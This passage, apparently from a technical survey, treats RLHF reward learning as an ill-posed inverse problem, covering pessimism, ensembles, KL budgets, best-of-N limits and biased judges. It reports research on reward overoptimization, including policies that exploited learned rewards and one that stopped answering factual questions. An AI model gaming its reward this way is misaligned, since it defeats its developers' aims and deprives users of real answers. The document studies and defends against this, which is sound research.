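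This is *pessimism*, and Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove what it achieves for rewards that are linear in d known features. They assume that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the true weights have length at most B. Let Σ be the average of zzᵀ over the n compared pairs. With 95% probability, the pessimistic policy falls short of the best policy's true reward by at most

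C · √((d + 3)/(κ²n) + λB²) · ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2)(φ* − v)‖.

C is a universal constant, and λ is a small number the developer chooses. κ is the value of p(1 − p) at a gap equal to the largest reward the assumptions allow, which is 0.018 when that reward is 4. The vector φ* holds the average features of the best policy's responses, and v is a reference vector.

The square root shrinks as comparisons accumulate, provided λ shrinks too. The last factor, the *coverage* condition, is small if the average difference between the best policy's responses and the reference lies in directions in which compared pairs often differed. In the example, with λ near zero, this factor is 1 for a best policy that adds one unit of quality and 100 for one that adds ten units of length.

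The comparisons need to cover only the best policy, because the penalty already discourages policies that rely on directions outside the comparisons. If the comparisons don't cover the best policy, the pessimistic policy still does nearly as well as any policy they do cover.

Scores are measured from a reference v because comparisons determine only differences between scores. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives no information about the weight of the first feature, so the first response's score is arbitrarily uncertain when measured from zero. Its uncertainty is modest when measured from the second response. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

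Maximum likelihood without the penalty has no such guarantee. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses in which choosing the highest-scoring one loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, regardless of the number of comparisons, n. The loss from the pessimistic choice shrinks as 1/√n. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor across all problems with the same degree of coverage.

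The bound B is prior information. If compared pairs never differed in some feature, only B limits how much that feature could matter. Backus needed a similar bound to estimate the magnetic field at the surface of the Earth's core, and took it from the heat that flows out of the planet. Increasing or decreasing that bound by several factors of ten hardly changed the conclusions. A developer can run the same check with B. If a response looks safe at one value of B and terrible at a slightly larger one, the judgment that it is safe depends mostly on the choice of B.

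Even where the theorem applies, pessimism passes over good responses that nobody has compared, and its standard errors cover only chance variation in the labels, not a preference for long answers that all the annotators share. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that their algorithm may not be directly implementable for a neural network, and they see the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy as a rough substitute. If new labels are available, their analysis suggests collecting them for the pairs whose reward gap has the largest standard error.

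### Exploited responses as outliers

Miao and colleagues proposed a version of pessimism for neural networks. Their reward model, described earlier, uses an information bottleneck to compress each response into a code. They trained policies against such models, then compared the codes of the policies' responses with those of the starting model's responses. When GPT-4 identified a response as exploiting the reward, its code lay far outside the cluster of the starting model's codes, while the codes of other responses stayed within it. They found this pattern with four language models and 15 datasets.

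They measure how far out a response lies by its Mahalanobis distance, which divides the deviation in each direction by the cloud's spread in that direction. In the quality-and-length example, the same operation makes ten units of length count as 100. Their method penalizes this distance during policy training, which they prove is equivalent to pessimistic reinforcement learning in the space of codes. They also use the distance as a warning sign. If the codes followed a Gaussian distribution, about 1% of the starting model's responses would lie beyond a certain distance, so a much larger share among the trained policy's responses is a reason to stop training.

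The theorem of Zhu and colleagues depends on how the two responses in each compared pair differed, which is not quite what the cloud of codes describes. The two should roughly agree if annotators compared responses from the starting model, but they can disagree if the responses came from other models, since a response may be typical of the starting model and still have features that no annotator judged.

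The bottleneck also hides changes in whatever it discards. Suppose it drops factual accuracy because accuracy rarely decided a comparison. An inaccurate answer then gets the same code as an otherwise identical accurate one, and so the same score and distance. Becoming inaccurate doesn't increase the policy's reward, but if accuracy declines for some other reason, the alarm won't detect it.

### Why smoothness is not enough

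The standard errors in the example assume that the tenth unit of length is worth as much as the first. But people may like longer answers up to a point and then tire of them. If rewards at least change smoothly, a good fit on the compared answers may remain good somewhat beyond them.

Suppose the compared answers are between 100 and 300 words long, and the fitted reward is within 0.01 of the true one at every length in that range. If the error is a polynomial in length, a classical result on Chebyshev polynomials gives the largest possible error at 400 words.

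| Degree of the polynomial | Largest possible error at 400 words |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 2,600 |

Every polynomial has derivatives of all orders, so requiring smoothness in that sense excludes none of these errors. Some other functions with derivatives of all orders are zero between 100 and 300 words and arbitrarily large at 400. The earlier theorem for deep reward models assumes a smooth reward, but it bounds the average loss only on prompts like those in the data.

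A stronger assumption is that the reward is *analytic*, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. The values of an analytic function on any interval, however short, determine it everywhere. Extending the function from such an interval is called *analytic continuation*. It satisfies Hadamard's uniqueness condition but badly fails his stability condition.

The magnetic field that Backus studied is an example. If we ignore sources outside the core, perfect measurements at the Earth's surface would determine the field down to the core. The field is a sum of patterns of degree l = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with finer detail at higher degrees. The surface is 1.83 times as far from the Earth's centre as the edge of the core, so each pattern weakens by a factor of 1.83^(l+2) on the way up. Calculating the field at the core from the surface data therefore multiplies any error in the degree-10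 pattern by about 1,400, and in the degree-20 pattern by about 600,000.

Reducing the noise tenfold therefore adds only about four degrees of detail. If we reduce random noise by averaging, those four degrees take 100 times as much data. Mathematicians speak of *logarithmic stability* when accuracy improves only with the logarithm of the noise level. With the heat-flow bound, Backus could resolve the core's field up to degree 8 or 11, depending on how he treated magnetism in the crust. He could estimate the field's average over a disc on the core's surface, but not its value at a single point.

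We know of no law for human preferences comparable to the equation that governs the magnetic field, so a developer can't count on even logarithmic improvement.

In practice, the network's architecture determines how the reward extends beyond the compared cases. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) studies networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. It proves that a two-layer network's predictions quickly approach a straight line along any direction from the origin outside the training range. Such networks extrapolate linear functions well, but can match other functions there only if those functions are nearly linear along the same directions.

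A straight line is much safer than a polynomial of degree 10, but it can still rise where the true reward falls. Suppose the true reward of an answer with w words is −((w − 350)/100)², which peaks at 350 words. At 300 words it is −0.25 and rising by 0.01 per word. A network that continues at this slope gives a 600-word answer a reward of 2.75, but the true reward is −6.25. Reward models built on language models have a different architecture, and many rescale the final features to a roughly fixed size. Their scores therefore can't rise forever, but the comparisons don't determine where they level off.

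### Rewards that held up and rewards that did not

Some learned rewards have worked far outside their data. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) learned rewards for simulated robots and Atari games from poor but ranked demonstrations. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they collected demonstrations from an agent at successive stages of its training and kept only the worst 9, 12 or 24. They trained five small networks on 5,000 pairs of short clips, labeled according to the ranking of the demonstrations they came from, then trained a new agent on the networks' average score. Across the tasks, the new agents often performed more than twice as well as the best demonstration.

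Brown and colleagues credit the regularizing effect of many pairwise constraints. A single ranked pair, for instance, rules out the reward that is zero everywhere. Another explanation is that clips from an improving runner presumably differ mostly in speed, so an agent that runs faster than any demonstration moves further along a direction that the comparisons cover well. The true reward for this robot is also close to linear, and the researchers gave the agent a fixed penalty for using its joints too forcefully. This prior information may have blocked some ways of exploiting the learned reward.

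Reward learning has also failed on the same robot. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) learned a reward while an agent trained on it, using the agent's own clips for the comparisons. They then froze the reward and trained a second agent on it from scratch. When the first agent practiced more between rounds of comparisons, it performed better but the second agent performed worse, even though the number of comparisons stayed the same.

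The researchers suspect that the mix of clips caused this. When the agent had practiced the most, nearly all the compared clips showed good running, so the reward model was trained on few examples of the transition from bad to good. A new agent starts out running badly, and the comparisons provide hardly any guidance at that stage. Brown and colleagues used demonstrations that began with an almost untrained agent, which may be why a new agent could learn from their reward. A developer who reuses an old reward model to train a new language model faces a similar risk, even if the reward model worked well the first time.

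A reward can also fail when the environment changes. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) studies rewards inferred from two experts who share a reward but act in different environments. Each environment has its own null space of reward changes that don't affect the expert's behaviour. If the two null spaces share only constant shifts, perfect knowledge of both experts' behaviour determines the reward up to a constant, and the reward transfers to any environment.

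With finite data this condition is too weak. In one example, actions have no influence on what happens next in the first environment and hardly any in the second. The condition holds, but both experts are nearly optimal under a learned reward that is exactly the negative of the true one. In a third environment, where actions do affect what happens next, this reward leads to very poor behaviour.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how far the null spaces are from parallel, using *principal angles*, which extend the angle between two lines to spaces of higher dimension. The first principal angle is always zero because of the shared constant, so the second one, θ₂, is what matters. They prove that the loss in a new environment is at most a constant times

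(how far the experts are from optimal under the learned reward) / sin²(θ₂/2).

Reducing θ₂ from 60 degrees to 6 makes this bound about 90 times larger. The old condition, that θ₂ is above zero, determines only uniqueness, while stability depends on how large θ₂ is. With a discount factor of 0.9, four actions and the usual entropy bonus for randomness, one factor of the bound's constant is alone about 17 million, so the theorem is better evidence about what helps transfer than about how much data a developer needs. In a simulated grid with wind, the two experts faced winds from different directions, and stronger winds increased the angle and improved transfer, as the theorem predicts. These results concern demonstrations, and extending them to comparisons would require a separate proof.

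### Do ensembles measure the uncertainty?

A common way to estimate a network's uncertainty is to train several networks and see where their predictions differ. This works only if the predictions differ wherever the data don't determine the answer.

In the quality-and-length example, if a developer fits five models to the same 10,000 comparisons with different random seeds and trains each to convergence, all five arrive at the same weights, because the likelihood has a single maximum. They give the same score to the answer that is ten units longer, even though that score has a standard error of 2.0. Training each model on a different random resample of the comparisons would reveal this uncertainty, because their length weights would then vary by about 0.2.

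Resampling doesn't help with a feature that never differs within a compared pair. As described earlier, gradient descent leaves the weight on such a feature at its starting value, so any disagreement between models about it comes from their initialization. Networks trained end to end do differ after training on the same data, but nothing ensures that the size of their disagreement matches their error.

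Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues ran the largest test of this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. From each one they trained five reward models per task, which gave 25 for every task and size. The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points for any task and size.

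The models diverged when they were used to choose responses. Two reward models with different pretraining picked a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time, on both summaries and helpful dialogue. When one reward model chose the answer, others that shared its pretraining rated the choice much more favourably than those that did not, and larger models did not close this gap. Training a policy on one of the reward models increased the disagreement further. An ensemble whose members all start from one pretrained network therefore understates the uncertainty. In 2022, Gleave and Irving had suspected that shared pretraining explained the disappointing results of their own ensembles.

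Ensembles whose members had different pretraining did better than ensembles whose members had the same pretraining, and both did better than single models. But Eisenstein and colleagues found errors that all the members shared. Policies trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic layouts. All the members were trained on the same preference data, and their pretraining drew on the same collection of web text.

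Reward models can agree closely and still be wrong if they share errors. Suppose each of five models has an error with variance 1, and 90% of that variance is common to all five. The models then differ from one another with a standard deviation of about 0.3, but their average has a typical error of about 0.96. Adding more models could reduce that only to about 0.95. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a corresponding result for policies. As an ensemble grows, the policy approaches the one that is best for the members' average reward, including any bias they share. If they share no bias, that is the policy for the true reward.

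Ensembles nevertheless improve results. In the best-of-n experiments described earlier, Coste and colleagues also combined the scores of five reward models trained with 25% of the labels flipped. They tried the average score, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. All three improved the final true reward by up to about 75% over a typical single model. The true reward eventually started to fall with the average alone, but not with the other two. When they trained policies by reinforcement learning, those two scores needed only a small additional penalty for moving away from the starting policy. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

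McKinney and colleagues show why averaging reward networks can work, using a small simulated world with two rooms. The agent is supposed to stay in the inner room. The first agent rarely left it, so there was little data on the outer room, and single reward networks sometimes gave the outer room high scores by accident. Many new agents trained from scratch on such a network earned almost no true reward. Averaging five networks trained on resampled data removed these failures, because the networks rarely gave accidental high scores in the same places.

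The two sets of findings are compatible. Ensembles reduce accidental errors, and the flipped labels in Coste and colleagues' experiment produce many of these. The experiment could not reveal biases that human annotators share, because its labels came from a larger reward model. Ensemble members can all learn such biases, so their agreement is only weak evidence that a score is right, although their disagreement is a good reason to distrust it.

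A developer can test how much agreement depends on shared assumptions by varying those assumptions. In Rodgers's equation, changing the prior moves the estimate by (I − A) times the change. If the ridge penalty in the example pulls both weights towards 0.4 instead of zero, the score of an answer ten units better in quality rises by 0.04, while the score of an answer ten units longer rises by 2. For a reward network, the nearest equivalent is an ensemble whose members start from different pretrained models, preferably from different developers. Comparing the members would still not reveal the effect of assumptions that all those models share.

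## How hard to optimize a policy against the learned reward

Optimization favours the responses that a reward model overrates, so developers limit how far a policy may move from its starting point. Weight decay and early stopping regularize the reward estimate itself, and this limit is a second regularizer that acts on the use of that estimate.

### What the KL penalty does

RLHF maximizes E_π[r] − λ·KL(π‖π₀), where π₀ is the starting policy. We now write λ instead of β for the weight of the penalty, because it does the same job as λ in ridge regression. For a single prompt, the closed form from the first section is

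π_λ(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/λ) / Z, with Z = Σ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/λ).

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = λ ln(π_λ(y)/π₀(y)) + λ ln Z. If we substitute this into the objective, the terms in π₀ cancel and leave

λ ln Z − λ·KL(π‖π_λ).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π_λ. The *tilted policy* π_λ is therefore the unique best policy.

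For any fixed λ, small errors in r cause only small changes in π_λ, which is the first of Burger's two conditions for a regularizer. If the learned reward is within ε of the true one for every response, the probabilities that the two tilted policies assign to any response differ by at most a factor of e^(2ε/λ). For ε = 0.5, this factor is 2.7 when λ is 1 and about 22,000 when λ is 0.1.

Errors are rarely spread so evenly. Suppose the true rewards of the starting policy's responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the learned reward is exact except on one response in 10,000. Those responses have a true reward of −5 and a learned reward of 5.

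| λ | KL from the start (nats) | Share of bad responses | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.04 | 0.95 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 4.4% | 1.58 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 23% | 2.69 | 0.39 |
| 0.4 | 5.7 | 54% | 3.85 | −1.56 |

The learned reward keeps rising as the penalty weakens, but the true reward peaks near λ = 0.7 and then collapses. This is overoptimization.

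The KL penalty is cruder than a ridge penalty. Ridge shrinks the reward most in directions that the comparisons determine poorly, while the KL penalty does not depend on the comparisons. The KL penalty for moving towards a rare response is the same whether annotators have judged that response a thousand times or never. Pessimistic estimation distinguishes these two cases, but it requires a standard error for each score.

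Best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers from π₀, limits the policy without a penalty. A larger N means weaker regularization. The resulting policy's KL divergence from π₀ is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 nats for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000.

Best-of-N can't make any response more than N times as likely as it is under π₀. With N = 16, the bad responses in the example make up at most 0.16% of the answers, however high their learned reward. The tilted policy has no such limit. At λ = 0.7, raising the learned reward of the bad responses from 5 to 8 would raise their share from 4.4% to 77%.

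### The gold-reward experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the experimental design that much later work follows. They replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, and labelled the answer it scored higher in each pair as the preferred one. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels, then optimized a policy against each one and tracked the gold reward.

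If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-N
- d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. Both curves rise, peak and fall. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-N and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then checked its predictions in an experiment that went up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

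Larger reward models had a smaller β, so gold reward declined less when a policy was strongly optimized against them. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that point more data helped, though the constants changed less regularly with data than with model size. Training for four epochs on the same comparisons gave the same gold reward as training for one, while one epoch on four times as many comparisons gave substantially higher gold reward.

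Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty made the gold reward settle earlier but did not change the gold reward at a given KL divergence. Its effect therefore resembled early stopping, much as ridge regression resembles early-stopped gradient descent. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a KL limit chosen for one method may not suit the other.

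Random error alone doesn't explain why the gold reward falls. Suppose that the learned reward is the true reward plus an independent error, that both are normal, and that both average zero. Responses with a learned reward of x then have an average true reward of

x · Var(true)/(Var(true) + Var(error)).

This factor has the same form as the ridge filter s/(s + λ). If the two variances are equal, the true reward still rises, but only half as much as the learned reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to responses unlike those in the training data, for which the link between learned and true reward weakens.

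The exact formulas deserve less weight than the general shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well.

The gold reward doesn't always fall, either. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters with a KL penalty of weight 0.005. The gold reward levelled off while the learned reward kept rising, and by the end, 41% to 66% of the gain in learned reward had no matching gain in gold reward. With a weight of 0.001, the gold reward fell slightly from its peak, by 0.07 standard deviations.

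An average can stay level while behaviour changes greatly. After training against a Llama-based reward model, two policies left 67% and 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21% before. They typically explained how to look the answer up instead.

With best-of-64, the unmatched share of the gain was smaller for reward models trained on more comparisons. It was 42% with 5,000 comparisons, 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000.

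### A KL budget that grows with the data

Aouad and colleagues ask how the KL budget K should depend on the number of comparisons M. In their model, every response has an independent true reward, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a new prompt with probability p. Someone chooses the M pairs to compare without knowing the rewards or the new prompt. They prove that any policy based on these comparisons, if it stays within K nats of the starting policy, gains at most

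σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

in expected true reward.

The proof bounds the gain in two ways. The first uses a general inequality that limits how much the average of a quantity can change when a distribution moves by K nats. For normal rewards, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The second bound comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about responses that don't appear in them, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average, and the policy can't do better than the best suitable response in the data. The expected maximum of m normal draws is at most σ√(2 ln m), and a slightly more careful argument gives σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). This bound would hold even if the comparisons revealed the exact reward of every response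 in them.

Aouad and colleagues also show that suitable data can come close to the bound. They take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair. For fixed p, when both K and M are large, the resulting gain is smaller than the bound by a factor of at most about √2, whether or not the labels are noisy.

They conclude that K should grow like ln(pM). A smaller budget wastes information, and a larger one risks overoptimization without raising the bound. If p is 0.001, the limit set by 300,000 comparisons is 3.6σ, and the policy needs a budget of at least 6.4 nats to reach it. With 3 million comparisons, the limit is 4.2σ and the minimum budget is 8.7 nats. In best-of-N sampling, these budgets correspond to N of about 1,600 and 16,000. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify about ten times as many samples but raise the limit by only 17%.

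This is an a priori rule in the sense of regularization theory, although Aouad and colleagues don't describe it that way. The classical rule needs the smoothness r of the true solution, and this one needs p, which is just as hard to know. But mistakes about p have a fairly small effect, because an error of a factor of ten changes K by only 2.3 nats.

The proof also suggests why a budget is needed. In the result about suitable data, the learned reward of each response is the posterior mean of its true reward given the comparisons. The expected learned reward then equals the expected true reward for every policy chosen using the data, so optimizing harder never lowers the true reward on average. Ridge regression with the right penalty gives a posterior mean in the linear Gaussian case, so a perfect regularizer for the reward model would make the KL penalty unnecessary. In practice nobody knows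 the right prior, and the KL penalty partly makes up for that.

### How well the data support this budget

To test the predicted growth, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. They trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on datasets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each trained 
reward model, they sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-N reached at any N.

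The theory predicts that this peak grows as a + b√(ln M). For the smallest reward model, this formula explained 99.2% of the variance in the peaks, compared with 80.3% for a formula in √M and 57.1% for one in M. A formula in ln M explained 99.0%, and it fitted slightly better than the predicted one when a third of the labels were flipped. For the two larger models with clean labels, the predicted formula fitted significantly better than all three alternatives. Replacing best-of-N with the tilted policy gave similar results.

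This is good evidence that the benefit of more comparisons grows very slowly, but weaker evidence for the budget rule, because the rule is about the location of the peak and the fits describe its height. The researchers also found each peak using the gold reward. As noted earlier, the larger datasets also meant longer training.

The theorem doesn't explain the experiment very directly either. The test prompts were all new, so their answers had not appeared in the comparisons. If the theorem is applied literally, p was therefore zero and no gain was possible. But the reward models did improve the answers, because they generalized from features that old and new answers share, and the theorem leaves such features out. The gold rewards also weren't normally distributed for any of the four prompts the researchers examined. The theory therefore provides a plausible formula whose constants come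 from the experiment.

### Stopping by the angle between two rewards

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a stopping rule from geometry. They study environments with finitely many states and actions, and describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. The expected reward is a linear function of these frequencies. The frequencies that policies can achieve form a polytope, a solid with flat faces.

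Optimization starts inside the polytope and moves straight in the direction that raises the learned reward fastest. If the learned and true rewards point less than 90 degrees apart, the true reward rises as well. When the path reaches a face, it turns to follow it, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

Suppose, for example, that a policy can vary the quality and the length of its answers, each between −1 and 1, starting from 0. The learned reward is quality + ½ length, and the true reward is quality − ½ length. The path runs straight to quality 1 and length ½, where the true reward is 0.75. Quality can't rise further, so the path continues to length 1, and the true reward falls to 0.5.

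The stopping rule needs an upper bound θ on the angle between the two rewards. It divides the learned reward gained per unit of distance by the rate that would apply if no face were in the way. Optimization stops when this ratio falls below sin θ, because going further would lower some reward within θ of the learned one. In the illustration, the angle is 53 degrees and sin θ is 0.8. The ratio is 1 on the first stretch and 0.45 along the face, so the rule stops the policy where it meets the face, which is where the true reward is highest.

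Karwowski and colleagues tested 30,400 combinations of environment, true reward and learned reward in simulated grids, trees and random environments. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. The rule prevented every such fall, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because it is designed to prevent a fall for every reward within the angle θ, and most of those would have kept rising.

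The angle θ has the same role as the noise level δ in the discrepancy principle. Setting θ too large is safe but stops optimization too early. If θ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result may be as bad as with no stopping rule. As with the Bakushinskii veto, protection against the worst case requires knowing how large the error can be.

The angle θ is in one respect harder to estimate than the noise level δ. A developer can estimate δ from repeated judgements of the same pairs because it describes the labels, but θ depends on the whole reward, including parts that no comparison has tested. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data or from expert judgements of the true reward. For a language model, it is also impractical to compute the frequencies exactly, so a developer could at best approximate the rule.

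### When best-of-N works

Sriraman and Block (2026) prove in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that best-of-N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor when N is well chosen. This seems to contradict Huang and colleagues' proof a year earlier that best-of-N is suboptimal.

Huang and colleagues measure success by expected true reward, while Sriraman and Block measure it by how often an answer beats one from the starting policy. A win rate counts a slightly worse answer and a disastrous one as the same loss. If 1% of a policy's answers are dangerous, they lower its win rate by at most one percentage point. Sriraman and Block's newer result is therefore reassuring about style and ordinary quality, but not about rare, serious harm.

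Suppose the reward model misranks a share ε of pairs from the starting policy. Sriraman and Block bound the shortfall in win rate, up to a constant, by N·ε·ln(1/ε) plus a coverage term. The first term grows with N because a larger sample contains more overrated answers. The coverage term shrinks with N but is large if the starting policy seldom produces the kind of answer we want. If only one answer in 1,000 is of that kind, N has to be around 1,000 to find one, and with a sample that large, errors that affect one answer in 1,000 matter too.

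The bound is informative only for very accurate reward models. If the reward model ranks 5% of pairs wrongly, the first part of the bound (ignoring the constant) already exceeds 1 at N = 7, and a shortfall in win rate can never be larger than 1.

Sriraman and Block also propose a safer version, which draws N answers and returns one at random from the top N/M. With N = 1,000 and M = 16, it picks from the best 63. Only M controls the strength of the optimization, so drawing more answers does no harm.

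The outcome at large N depends on the most extreme errors. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out several cases in which the true reward is bounded.

| Error in the learned reward | Average true reward as N grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | keeps rising |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | rises to a plateau |
| Heavy-tailed, such as Student's t | rises, then returns to the level of a random answer |
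| Normal, but most variable for bad answers | can end below the level of a random answer |

In the first three cases, the error is independent of the true reward. A very high score can come from a very good answer or from a very large error. If errors are normally distributed, slightly larger errors are much rarer, so a very high score is strong evidence of a good answer. If errors are heavy-tailed, slightly larger errors are almost as common, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality.

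Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study problems whose answers are either correct or incorrect. Suppose both groups have normally distributed scores, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, best-of-N first improves and later fails almost always. The turn comes at roughly

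n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

With means one unit apart and standard deviations of 1 and 1.3, n* is about 260. Lowering the second standard deviation to 1.2 raises n* to about 270,000.

Estimating n* is therefore also an ill-conditioned problem. With 100 labelled answers of each kind, the difference of 0.3 between the standard deviations has a standard error of about 0.12. Changing that difference by one standard error gives an n* of about 18 in one direction and 2.6 million in the other.

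Yano and colleagues also offer a rule that needs no labels. It fits two normal distributions to the scores of the answers to one problem, treats the higher-scoring group as correct, and stops sampling at the estimated n*. With a reward model for which accuracy was especially prone to decline at large N, the rule improved accuracy and saved samples on the datasets where the decline occurred, but it brought no improvement on those where accuracy kept rising. The assumption that the higher-scoring group is correct can't be checked from the scores. Gui and colleagues tested a simpler measure based only on the spread of the scores and found that it did worse than chance at predicting where a limit on N would help.

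### What a small audit can tell

A developer can check some of a reward model's favourite answers by hand. Gui and colleagues show how much a single set of checked answers reveals. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of answers whose score lies at quantile u. The average true reward of best-of-N is then

∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du.

At N = 64, best-of-N sampling picks an answer from the top 1% of scores nearly half the time. If each answer in a pool has a score and a correct label, we can compute the result for every N up to the pool size without sampling again.

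Gui and colleagues tested 13 learned reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. They chose a limit on N using half of the prompts and tested it on the other half. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, the highest-scoring eighth of the answers was correct less often than average, and all six involved writing code. Limiting N in those cases raised accuracy by 9 percentage points over N = 32. Across all 65 combinations, the gain was 0.9 points. Ordinary ranking accuracy was about as good at predicting where a limit would help, but it doesn't indicate what the limit should be.

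An audit of best-of-N sampling can't certify values of N larger than the number of answers in its pool. Suppose a reward model fails only on the top 0.01% of its scores. At N = 32, these failures change the average true reward by at most 0.3% of its range, but at N = 10,000 the change can reach 63%. This may partly explain why Gui and colleagues found few failures, while Yano and colleagues, who had 10,000 answers per problem, reported a decline more often.

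Choosing N also requires enough test prompts. One reward model in the tests by Gui and colleagues was most accurate at N = 2 and 6 percentage points less accurate at N = 32. If the answers chosen at the two values of N differ in correctness on 20% of prompts, it takes about 220 prompts for a loss of that size to exceed two standard errors. That is a modest number to check when choosing N, but far too few to detect a rare disaster.

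During reinforcement learning, the policy starts to produce answers that were practically absent from the original pool, so a developer has to check new answers as training proceeds. *EvalStop* (2026) stops training when scores on downstream tasks decline, and reports that this is a better signal than the training loss or the learned reward. An audit before training can still help. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared policies trained against various flawed verifiers and found that errors identified in a prior audit explained 77% of the variation in the later loss of true reward for optimistic verifiers and 88% for pessimistic ones.

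Wang and colleagues built the checks into training. They replaced the learned reward with the gold reward on a random share of responses, and penalized responses whose learned reward was much too high. Checking 20% of responses with small penalties produced a policy that separate judge models preferred to the starting policy 71% of the time. Checking 2% with penalties ten times as large gave 67%, about the same as no checks. Their training runs generated about 307,000 responses, so checking 20% takes about 61,000 gold scores. A model could supply these easily, but having people supply them would cost as much as a large preference dataset.

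## When the model of the human judge is wrong

Every method so far assumes the forward map is correct. For comparisons, that map is the Bradley-Terry model, which may misdescribe how judges turn rewards into choices. Collecting more labels averages out their noise but doesn't correct an error in the forward map.

### A bias that more data cannot remove

Suppose judges care about the true reward r but also, without meaning to, favour a confident tone as though it were worth 0.5. If t is 1 for a confident answer and 0 for a hesitant one, A beats B with probability

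σ(r(A) − r(B) + 0.5(t(A) − t(B))).

These choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with r + 0.5t in place of r. A flexible enough reward model therefore converges to r + 0.5t, apart from the usual constant.

If two answers are equally good but differ in tone, the judges pick the confident one 62% of the time. After 25 comparisons of such pairs, the estimated reward gap is typically 0.5 give or take 0.4, which could easily be chance. After 10,000, it is 0.50 give or take 0.02, because the extra data reduce the noise without correcting the judges' bias toward confident answers.

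Validation on held-out comparisons from the same judges favors the biased reward over the true one. On these pairs, the biased reward has an expected loss of 0.663 nats, exactly the noise floor, while the true reward has a loss of 0.693. A developer who relied on validation would therefore keep the biased reward model and reject a corrected one. With a small KL penalty, policy training would then amplify the bias, as in the earlier example of a reward that was 0.5 too high.

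### Fitting with an inexact forward map

Inverse-problem theory has a standard treatment for a forward map that we know only approximately. Let A be the true linear map and A_h the one we use, with ‖A − A_h‖ ≤ h. If the data g lie within δ of Aθ, then even the true weights θ can miss the data under A_h by as much as

δ + h‖θ‖.

Error in the map adds to the noise level, so the discrepancy principle has to stop fitting at this larger misfit. *Variational regularisation for inverse problems with imperfect forward operators* (2020) notes that the principle needs this change when h bounds the map's error. The paper's own method instead uses the uncertainty about the map to constrain the solution, and the original principle then works.

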